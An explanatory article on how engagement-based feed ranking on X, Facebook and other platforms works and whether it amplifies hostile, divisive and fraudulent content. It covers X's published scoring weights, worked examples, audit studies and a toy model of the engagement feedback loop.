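# How engagement ranking, comment sections and advertising spread hostile, divisive and fraudulent content

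## How large platforms use feeds, comments and advertising

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit let people publish, react to and comment on posts and videos. The first thing a visitor usually sees is a feed, a scrolling list of posts that software has chosen and ordered for that person. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by engagement-based ranking, which places a post higher the more likely the user seems to react to it. Engagement is the industry's word for recorded reactions, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Critics worry that this ranking favours hostile, divisive and fraudulent material.

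### One visit to a feed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publicly describes how Facebook's feed works in *Facebook Feed AI system*. When a person opens Facebook, the software first gathers everything that their friends, groups and followed Pages have shared, except posts flagged for breaking the site's rules. It then uses signals about each post to predict how valuable the person will find it, and sorts the posts accordingly. A separate system supplies out-of-network posts, which are recommended posts from accounts the person does not follow. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that the software finds these by searching a portion of the public photos, videos and links on Facebook. Another system chooses which advertisements to insert and when. Meta (2026) told investors in January that it increasingly looks for the times when a person is more interested in seeing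 an advertisement.

Platforms usually rank the comments under a post too. Facebook orders them by a score based partly on each comment's relevance to the post and partly on its popularity among all viewers, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*. Instagram users can switch to newest first or put comments from paying Meta Verified subscribers at the top, according to Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system*.

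The platform records what the person does throughout the visit. In April 2023 the ranking software at Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet. These include retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A person can linger without deciding to, so even staring at a post in disbelief gives the platform data.

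### Why an advertising business wants time and reactions

Meta took in $60.8 billion between April and June 2026, almost 98% of it ($59.4 billion) from advertising (Meta, 2026). About 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in June. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026).

Advertising revenue is the number of advertisements shown multiplied by their average price. In that second quarter, the number grew 14% from a year earlier and the price 12%, which together roughly account for the 27% rise in advertising revenue. A platform can show more advertisements by placing them more densely among posts, or by attracting more people and keeping them scrolling for longer. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed an 18% rise in the number of advertisements in the last quarter of 2025 mainly to users and engagement, and less to changes in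 density.

Meta credited its recommendation systems with increasing time spent in the third quarter of 2025 by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, its text-based app. In the next quarter, ranking and product changes raised views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos by 7%. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said these changes had a larger effect on revenue than any other quarter's Facebook launches in the previous two years. Meta also uses people's reactions to help choose which advertisements to show. Improvements to its advertising model, including the use of longer histories of user behaviour, increased ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%.

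A platform can earn advertising money from hostile posts even if nobody who works there wants them, because an insult that holds a reader for another minute leaves room for as many advertisements as a recipe that does the same. Platforms also have commercial reasons to keep the worst material out. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop attended by academics and people from seven platforms. It reports that most platforms also rank by scores for quality, partly to satisfy advertisers and regulators and partly because bad content can drive users away over time. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months.

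### Why platforms count reactions instead of asking people

Meta's engineers wrote in 2022 that likes and other interactions give the company billions of examples to learn from. Meta doesn't have to ask users for these examples, but their meaning is less clear. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at an awards show may like the celebrity, the show or the dress.

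Several platforms ask users directly about the content they are shown. Facebook asks a random share of users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matched their interests. When Facebook's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a person's interests, that person agreed only 48.3% of the time, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). A new model trained on the survey answers raised that figure to 63.2%, so more than a third of its positive predictions were still wrong.

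Few people ever see a survey, so software has to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the 2024 workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Satisfaction is also hard to measure in the one- or two-week experiments that engineers usually use to decide whether to launch a change. Clicks and views change within that time, but a ranking change seldom shifts overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

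Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Meta has seen the two conflict when users like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

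Engagement-based ranking follows people's revealed preferences, or what they do rather than what they say they want, and this is not obviously a mistake. A person who says they want only serious news but watches football clips may be giving in to an impulse, or may have given the survey a respectable answer. Milli and colleagues assume that the survey answer is the more reflective of the two, which seems reasonable when the question is about a particular tweet the person has just read.

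### From newest first to ranked

Early feeds on several platforms were reverse-chronological, listing recent posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Instagram and Twitter moved to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021. Meta says in *Ranking and content* that it ranks posts because most people have more waiting than they could browse in one session. The change also benefited platforms by increasing use. One estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The chronological feed is still available as an option. X, for instance, offers both a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, which researchers can compare.

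### Amplification depends on the comparison

Amplification is how much more of a given type of content a ranked feed shows than a specified comparison feed. If 8 of 100 posts in a person's ranked feed are hostile, compared with 5 of 100 in their chronological feed, the amplification ratio is 8 divided by 5, or 1.6.

Researchers report the same comparison in different ways. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio as a percentage increase, so 1.6 becomes 60%. For some of its analysis, it uses the difference between the two rates, which it calls the lift. Here the lift is 3 posts in every 100. It helps to look for both numbers, because a rare kind of post can have a high ratio and a small lift. If a feed goes from 1 hostile post in 1,000 to 2, the ratio is 2.0, but a person who reads 100 posts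 a day sees only one extra hostile post every ten days.

The ratio also depends on what the ranked feed is compared with. If the same feed, with 8 hostile posts in 100, is compared with a random sample of all posts on the platform, the ratio is 4 when 2 in 100 of the sampled posts are hostile and 0.8 when 10 in 100 are. In the second case, the feed has a smaller share of hostile posts than the platform as a whole. A chronological feed already reflects the user's choices about whom to follow, so someone who follows a dozen angry political commentators will see plenty of hostility even without ranking.

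Newest-first order is not neutral either, because it favors accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, published in 2026, models a followed account's chance of being seen as its share of all posts by followed accounts. Under this rule, someone who posts thirty times a day gets thirty times the visibility of someone who posts once. The paper's random comparison applies the same rule to every account, followed or not.

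Other studies use different baselines. Twitter's researchers, working with academics, randomly assigned users to a reverse-chronological feed in an experiment on about two million people, which *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes automated accounts with fixed interests. One of its baselines is how often matching videos appeared at the start of a run, before the feed had noticeably adapted. A ratio from that study measures how far a feed adapts to its user, so it is not directly comparable with a ratio from Twitter.

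Even the popular comparison of ranked with chronological feeds has limits. On X, only the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio reflects every difference between the two tabs, not just the ordering, as Morosini and colleagues point out. In experiments run by platforms, the "chronological" feed typically keeps some quality filters. A ratio above 1 also doesn't show that the ranking goes against what the user wants. People can choose which accounts to follow, but they can't easily choose which of an account's posts to see. Milli and colleagues note that someone might follow a columnist and prefer the angry columns, in which case the ranking would only be supplying what that person would have picked. They therefore also asked their participants about each tweet.

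### What the measurements mean

All these ratios depend on which posts are counted as hostile. To identify toxic content, meaning rude, insulting or threatening text, researchers mostly use a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled. Morosini and colleagues used one called Detoxify, which gives each post a score. They counted posts scoring above 0.5 as toxic, and a different threshold would change the count.

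Toxicity also differs from divisiveness. Calling a referee a brainless idiot would probably score as toxic, while a courteous paragraph saying that the other party's voters are ruining the country might not. To detect divisive posts, the same researchers built a separate classifier for polarization. A post counts as polarizing only if it distinguishes between social groups and sets them in moral conflict. Milli and colleagues measured something narrower, out-group animosity, which is hostility towards people on the other political side. They had participants judge whether each political tweet expressed it.

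Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100, so a person who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 45. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the gap in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The alternative feeds they tested narrowed it by about 1.5 degrees, equal to roughly two and a half years of that growth.

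Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If hostility scores have an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is a shift of 2 points. Milli and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 SD for out-group animosity in ranked tweets. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves the average from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 59th, and an effect of 0.03 SD moves it to about the 51st.

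The first effect cannot be called eight times the second, because the two numbers are measured against different spreads. Milli and colleagues divided by the spread among tweets in the chronological timeline. Stray and colleagues' 0.03 SD for affective polarization is based on the spread in an index of people's survey answers, which combines the thermometers with questions about social distance.

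### Three separate questions

Researchers can measure what a feed shows without studying users' feelings, and sometimes without any human users. In November 2024, Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, using a language model to decide what to like and whom to follow. Such accounts can record how many toxic posts they receive, but they can't be used to measure whether those posts change people's attitudes.

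A feed might give hostile posts a larger audience without changing what their writers post, or the writers might notice what gets attention and produce more of it. Someone who counted only what appeared on the screen could not tell the difference. Users also influence the feed, since ranking software learns from them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* repeats a common objection to audits with automated accounts, which is that the software may largely be reflecting preferences it has learned from real people.

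The third question is how exposure affects readers. They may grow angrier or colder towards the other party, or they may scroll past and forget. Answering this requires an experiment that changes some people's feeds at random and follows them afterwards. Stray and colleagues gathered evidence on all three questions from 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension logged 196 million items the participants saw and 1.2 million posts and comments they wrote, while surveys tracked their attitudes. Only the surveys could detect a growing dislike of the other party in people who never posted about it.

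## How a ranked feed scores a post

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). With some gaps, outsiders can follow a post through the code from when the software picks it up to when it appears in X's ranked "For You" feed. In August 2026 the company added the numbers that set how much each predicted reaction counts, so anyone can now work out by hand why one post would rank above another.

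### Gathering and filtering posts

*X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), X's introduction to the feed's code, describes what happens when a person opens the For You feed. A program called Home Mixer fetches their recent likes, replies and other reactions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts, mainly from two sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from followed accounts. Phoenix searches everybody else's posts. It represents the person and each post as lists of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. Someone who has spent the week replying to posts about a local election will tend to get more of them from accounts they don't follow.

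A few thousand candidate posts enter the pool, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the August code. The software removes duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted. It scores the rest and keeps the 50 with the highest scores, of which the person gets 35. The extra 15 allow for a second round of filters, which removes deleted posts, spam and gore after the scoring.

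This second round is stricter when the viewer doesn't follow the author. X then applies 26 extra checks, some of which use classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also catch some innocent posts. The same post can be hidden from non-followers and still reach followers. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's unofficial reading of the code from early December 2026, reports that a post labelled as insulting people never reaches the For You feeds of non-followers. If the label is accurate, that rule should stop much plain abuse from spreading, but it would probably do little about divisive posts that are politely worded.

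### From predictions to a score

Phoenix also scores posts, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from xAI's Grok-1 model. The network takes in the person's history and one candidate post, and estimates how likely the person is to take each of a list of actions. X's May description lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. Later versions have more, but outside readers disagree on how many. Mick counts 31 scores, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number at about sixty.

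X then combines the predictions with a simple sum:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, and Σ means "add up over all the actions". The weight is a fixed number that X sets for each action, positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones, such as reporting.

*X published the real rules of reach* (15 August 2026) copies the weights from X's public code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same main values, as does Social Media Today, which relied on Business Insider's reading of the code and rounded some of them. The table compares the weights from X's code with those Twitter published in 2023, as listed by PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools. A dash means that year's list has no such weight.

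| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote, or share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 |
| Negative feedback other than a report | −74 | −43.2 ("not interested"), −58.8 (mute), −31.2 (block) |
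| Report | −369 | −234 |

The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. A post with 50,000 likes therefore gets very little from the like term if the viewer is unlikely to like it. People often misread the weights as points added or subtracted for each existing like or report, and a claim circulated that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Past reactions can still matter indirectly, because X's model learns from people's engagement histories. A coordinated wave of reports might also affect moderation, which is separate from this sum.

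According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect how often an action happens as well as how much the company values it. People rarely copy links, so that action needs a big weight to have any influence on the score. If the probability of a copied link is 0.001, that term adds 0.02 to the score, while a 0.10 probability of a like adds 0.05. Social Media Today's claim that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like is therefore also misleading.

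### Two posts compared

In this invented example, the model predicts only likes, replies and reports for two original posts. Post A comes from an account the viewer follows. The viewer has a 0.10 probability of liking it and a 0.01 probability of replying. Post B comes from a stranger. The viewer is less likely to like it (0.02) but more likely to reply (0.05), and has a 0.0002 probability (2 in 10,000) of reporting it.

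Post A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.10

Post B: (0.5 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.05) − (234 × 0.0002) = 0.2132

X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which brings Post B down to 0.16. Post B still ranks first, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like Post A.

Post A overtakes Post B if the viewer and Post A's author follow each other. For original posts by mutual follows, X adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20, so Post A scores (0.5 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.01) = 0.25. X announced the change in July 2026, and its former head of product, Nikita Bier, has linked it to rage bait, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. The new reply weight is four times the old one, although Bier called the change a "15x boost". The bonus adds little to a friend's post that is unlikely to get a reply. For example, a holiday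 photo with a 0.001 probability of a reply gains only 0.015.

Nearly all of Post B's score comes from the reply term, and the formula doesn't account for what the reply will contain. A 0.05 probability of a reply adds 0.25 whether the viewer would thank the author or insult them. The negative weights are the main protection against posts that people reply to because they hate them, but this protection depends on the model estimating very rare events well. If the estimated probability of a report were 6 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, Post B would score 0.09 and rank below Post A. When a viewer would argue with a post but not report it, mute the author or tap "not interested", the negative weights don't lower the post's score.

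Viewing time can matter as much as any of these factors. At a weight of 0.004 per second, a predicted viewing time of 25 seconds adds 0.10 to a post's score, as much as Post A's entire score. This calculation uses only the weights, and the real contribution depends on how the model scales its estimate of viewing time.

X keeps changing the weights. Mick reports that by early December the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, while those for reports and copied links had stayed the same. With the new like weight and the same reply weight, Post A would score 0.12 and Post B 0.163, so Post B would still score higher.

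### Adjustments after the sum

X then makes several adjustments to the score, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five of them in order. First, if a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero. These posts rank below everything else but keep their order among themselves.

The second gives obscure posts a chance to be seen. The software can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. By December X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, according to Mick, and had restricted the trial to viewers who read the post's language.

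The feed then penalizes authors who have several posts in the same batch. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. A post that follows k others by the same author keeps 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k of its score. This reduces the advantage that frequent posters have in a newest-first feed, but only when their posts compete in the same batch, so an author who spaces them out avoids the penalty.

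The fourth adjustment is the 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts. X also applies it to replies and reposts by accounts the viewer follows, so only original posts from followed accounts are exempt. The reduction is fairly mild, and Post B, which started with more than twice Post A's score, stayed well ahead. The code also contains a much smaller multiplier, 0.00001, which would show brand-new users almost only posts from accounts they follow, but X has it switched off by default.

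Finally, the software reorders the selected posts, balancing each post's score against its similarity to the others so that the feed doesn't fill up with near-copies of one post.

The August code contains dozens of numbers that somebody chose, although X said in its May introduction that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". As the example shows, changing one of these numbers can reverse the order of two posts. X's statement may be a fair description of what goes into the neural network.

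In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and it has since started checking the top 200 candidates for these labels when it builds a feed. X says of posts with the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Without its reply term, Post B would have a score of −0.037 and drop to the bottom. Mick thinks this rule is probably live but couldn't confirm it, because the final switch isn't in the public code. Mick also found a rule called "negativity", still switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. Unlike the weights, this rule would use actual counts.

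### Where the advertisements go

X inserts advertisements after it has ranked the posts. By default, the software classifies the ranked posts as safe or unsafe for advertisers to appear beside, and places advertisements only among the safe ones. It may move ordinary posts to do this, so they may not appear in order of score. Suggested accounts to follow appear in the sixth position, and any survey about the feed appears in the twelfth.

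A post in the unsafe group can stay in the feed, but not directly beside an advertisement. X left its advertising auction out of the release, so how it chooses which advertisement fills a space is not public.

X also saves up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a refresh within that time can reuse them. The saved scores stay valid when the other candidates change because the model scores each post without comparing it with the others.

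### What X has released and what is missing

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023, and X updated it substantially in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and followed each decision back through the code until they reached either its source or something X had not published. They found 13 such gaps. For example, all 30 ranking weights in the code were set to 0.0 and the real values were stored elsewhere, so readers could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

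In January 2026 X published a rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not audit, in a new repository. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, promising a new release every four weeks. The January code showed the order of the steps and the form of the sum. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* reproduces part of the scorer, which has a named weight for each of 18 actions. X told users it had left out the weights' values "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release "redacted" and told Engadget that real auditing was "not really possible at all". Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, pointed out that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

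The next major update, on 15 May, included a small trained version of Phoenix, so people outside the company could run the search and ranking steps from start to finish on their own computers. X also added the code that places advertisements and Grox, a system that classifies posts and detects spam, but it still left out the weights.

X published them on 13 August, together with the filters and many of the settings. The release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also introduced a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing any labels X has put on their account or posts.

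X's August release addressed the most obvious complaint about the January one, but it still leaves out a lot. *What's missing*, an unofficial guide to the release, lists the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model and the instructions Grox uses to judge posts among the missing parts. X also hid several of the thresholds at which a post counts as severe by replacing them with 9.99. Bekavac and Mayer had found a similar problem in the 2025 code, which used labels such as "slop" and "low quality" without defining them. Outsiders can see what happens to a labeled post but can't check whether X labels some people's posts unfairly.

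The probabilities for Posts A and B are invented. To find out how the feed scores a real hostile post for a particular person, a researcher would need the live model and that person's history, and X has published neither. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University also wants to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever weights X chooses.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. Bekavac and Mayer show that even code published in good faith can easily mislead a reader. The 2025 release still contained unused old components, which referred to 36 settings that were no longer defined anywhere. A reader who didn't check which components were in use could have reported on mechanisms that X had already dropped.

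### Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter's first release included the weights, in a file that accompanied the ranking model. A reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply had 13.5 times the weight of a retweet and 27 times the weight of a like. Engadget and CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* both incorrectly equate a reply with 27 retweets. The largest positive weight, 75, went to the chance that the viewer would reply and the post's author would then engage with that reply.

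*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) explains that the 2023 model predicted a probability for each action, such as a like or a reply. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. Lazzaroni's description of it to Engadget, as a sum of the likes and replies a post had actually received, was incorrect. The 2026 system uses the same kind of sum, but a new model makes the predictions and some weights have changed. The reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5, while the like weight stayed at 0.5.

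With the 2023 weights for likes, replies and reports, Post A would have scored 0.185 and Post B 0.611 before any discount for strangers. Post B's score would have been 3.3 times Post A's, compared with 2.1 times under the August weights. This suggests that X now gives less of an advantage to posts that people answer but don't like. The comparison is rough, because different models may give different probabilities for the same post.

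The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a blue checkmark, which by then anyone could buy. The multiplier was 4 for viewers who followed the author and 2 for those who didn't. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer applies these multipliers. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but nobody outside X can tell how much difference it makes.

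The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* presented the heavy weight on negative feedback as a benefit, because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also warned that platforms adjust their weights often. Twitter had already changed the file once since publishing it.

### Facebook's 2018 formula

Facebook used a similar points system. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly conversations between friends and family. The details came out in 2021 through leaked documents. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises The Washington Post's analysis of them, which followed a report by The Wall Street Journal.

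According to the Journal, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, so a furious comment could earn as many points as a kind one. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the person who posted and the person who responded were. X now similarly adds a bonus when two people follow each other.

The angry-face reaction was one of the emojis worth five likes. Facebook's researchers found that posts attracting many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic material, and the company reduced the reaction's weight in stages. In September 2020 it cut the weight to zero and set the "love" and "sad" reactions at two likes each, the Post reported. Facebook could make that change because the angry face has its own button, whereas detecting an angry comment requires software that analyzes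 the text.

### TikTok, YouTube and Meta now

TikTok, YouTube and Meta have not published anything comparable to X's August release. Meta describes its Facebook system in general terms and says that its models and signals change frequently, so the 2018 points are no guide to the present feed. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, quoted by Bekavac and Mayer, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company is merging large language models with the systems that recommend posts and choose advertisements. If Meta follows X, more of its decisions will come from models that outsiders could not interpret from the code alone.

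European law requires the largest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language, but a platform can do so without disclosing the weight of any parameter. Most research on TikTok and YouTube therefore has to infer how posts are ranked from what the feeds show. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 studies that audited algorithms of all kinds. Only one had inspected source code directly, and it looked at news apps.

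## How angry replies train the feed

X's ranking formula gives a likely reply the same credit whether it would be friendly or angry. It counts "congratulations" under a friend's wedding photo and "you should be ashamed of yourself" under a politician's statement as one reply each.

An angry reply can affect the feed in two ways. It joins the recent history that X uses to find and score posts, so it can soon bring in more posts like the one that provoked it. X also trains its model on people's past reactions, so the reply helps train it to predict which posts get replies. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford University, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with posts "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it". Bernstein thinks platforms treat both as a wish for more.

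When asked, young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the content that tends to draw engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should put first.

### Users' values and the posts X promotes

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their ranked For You feed and their Following feed. Participants also answered a survey about the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and hedonism.

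A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a person followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach that person's For You feed. Among these posts, X was most likely to promote those about obeying rules, keeping society safe and respecting tradition. It was less likely to promote posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature.

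The researchers then compared these results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X promoted, repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
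| Values in posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People tend to follow accounts that share their values. The correlation between users' own values and those in followed accounts' posts was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. The correlation between users' values and those X promoted was −0.150 overall, a modest tilt against what users say they care about. This tilt came mainly from Democrats. The result for Republicans was close to zero and changed sign in the repeat study.

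Participants from both parties thought X's feed suited their values better than it actually did. The correlation between their own values and those they thought X promotes was 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a different test, in which people chose the values they wanted their feed to favor. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds.

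### Are replies to blame?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats see many posts they object to, argue with them and are then shown more. In the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds, participants liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

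This explanation is plausible, but the evidence about replies is thin. The data included 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65, so a few argumentative people could have produced the difference between the parties. The replies also came after the feeds they are supposed to explain, so at best they indicate how the same people had behaved earlier. Nobody outside X knows how much weight the ranking gave a reply in autumn 2024.

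An observational study can't show what these people's feeds would have looked like if they had replied to different posts. X could test this by ignoring predicted replies when it ranks posts for a randomly chosen group of users. Without such an experiment, other explanations remain possible. For example, posts about tradition and security may have been popular across X in the weeks before a presidential election, and the ranking may have promoted them to everyone. The study seems to compare each person's values with a single set of promotion figures for the whole sample, so a feed that favoured the same conservative values for everybody would appear to match Democrats' values less well even if no Democrat wrote angry replies.

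Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats might engage more often with posts they disagree with, but didn't want to speculate too much. According to the published paper, the explanation still needs a causal test with more data.

Some accounts of the study overstated its results. 404 Media reported that X shows Democrats more ragebait, or posts that provoke angry reactions, but the researchers measured values. A calm post about obeying the law can conflict with a reader's values without making them angry. Stanford HAI wrote that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study, which made up about 93% of interactions, suggest the opposite.

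### X's explanation and its fix

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the suspicion about replies when he responded to the study in August 2026. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to the ragebait people saw, and that X knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". This admission comes from someone who had access to X's data, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than about 65 replies.

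Bier also said that the problem was mostly fixed, and that the boost X gave to friends' posts in July had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported the change on 14 July as a boost for people's replies in their friends' comment sections. The code X published in August instead contains a bonus for friends' original posts.

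No outsider seems to have published a test of the 90% figure. Bier didn't define ragebait or give any numbers from before and after the change, and the feeds in the Epstein study are almost two years too old to help. Someone who had collected people's feeds before July could compare them with the same people's feeds now. They could also check whether ragebait fell most for people with many mutual follows, as it should have if the boost was responsible.

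The reduction may not have been so large for everyone. The bonus moves friends' posts above a stranger's infuriating post without lowering that post's own score, so a person with no mutual follows gets no benefit. A friend's infuriating post also gets the bonus. A tenfold drop might still be possible if most users have enough friends who post often to fill the top of their feeds. However, X's November labels for posts that fish for replies suggest that it didn't consider the July change sufficient.

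### A toy model of the loop

In this invented example, 10 of every 100 posts in a feed are hostile, and each hostile post gets 1.5 times as much engagement as an ordinary one. If the 90 ordinary posts get 90 reactions, the 10 hostile posts get 15, or 14.3% of the total. If the software fills the next feed in proportion to engagement, 14.3% of its posts will be hostile. The share rises to 20% in the second round and 27.3% in the third.

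If s is the hostile share in one round, the next is:

next share = 1.5s / (1.5s + 1 − s)

The ratio of hostile to ordinary posts grows by half each round. Hostile posts make up more than half of the feed after six rounds and 86% after ten. The users in this model never become angrier, because the 1.5 stays the same throughout, but the software acts on that moderate difference in every round.

Real feeds don't become entirely hostile, so something must reduce the advantage of 1.5 as the loop continues, possibly negative feedback. If enough people mute accounts that post hostile content or tap "not interested" on their posts, the ranking will lower the scores of similar posts. If this cut the advantage to 1.2, the hostile share after three rounds would be 16.1% instead of 27.3%. With an advantage below 1, the share would shrink. According to Mick, X raised its penalty for "not interested" four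 times between August and early December 2026. However, people who argue with a post may never tap the button.

Saturation also limits the growth. People have time for only so many arguments, and the tenth hostile post someone sees in a morning probably gets fewer replies than the first. Suppose the advantage falls steadily from 1.5, when 10% of the feed is hostile, to 1 when 20% is. The hostile share then rises from 10% to 14.3%, 17.6% and 19.3%, and levels off at 20%, twice where it started. X's penalties for repeated authors and near-identical posts may also limit how much of one quarrel appears in a feed.

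Users may also leave or spend less time on the platform, but this seems to be a weak limit in the short run. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one, even though users didn't prefer the political tweets it selected. Departures could even strengthen the loop if the people who most dislike hostile posts leave first. Those who remain would be more inclined to engage with such posts, and the advantage could rise above 1.5.

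### A loop that works without anger

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) describes a more complete mathematical model, in which nobody replies in anger. People can only "highlight" a news item, by liking or sharing it, and they do so only when they broadly agree with it. The ranking still favors extreme content, even though likes and reposts might seem a safer signal than replies, since they mostly matched people's values in the Epstein study.

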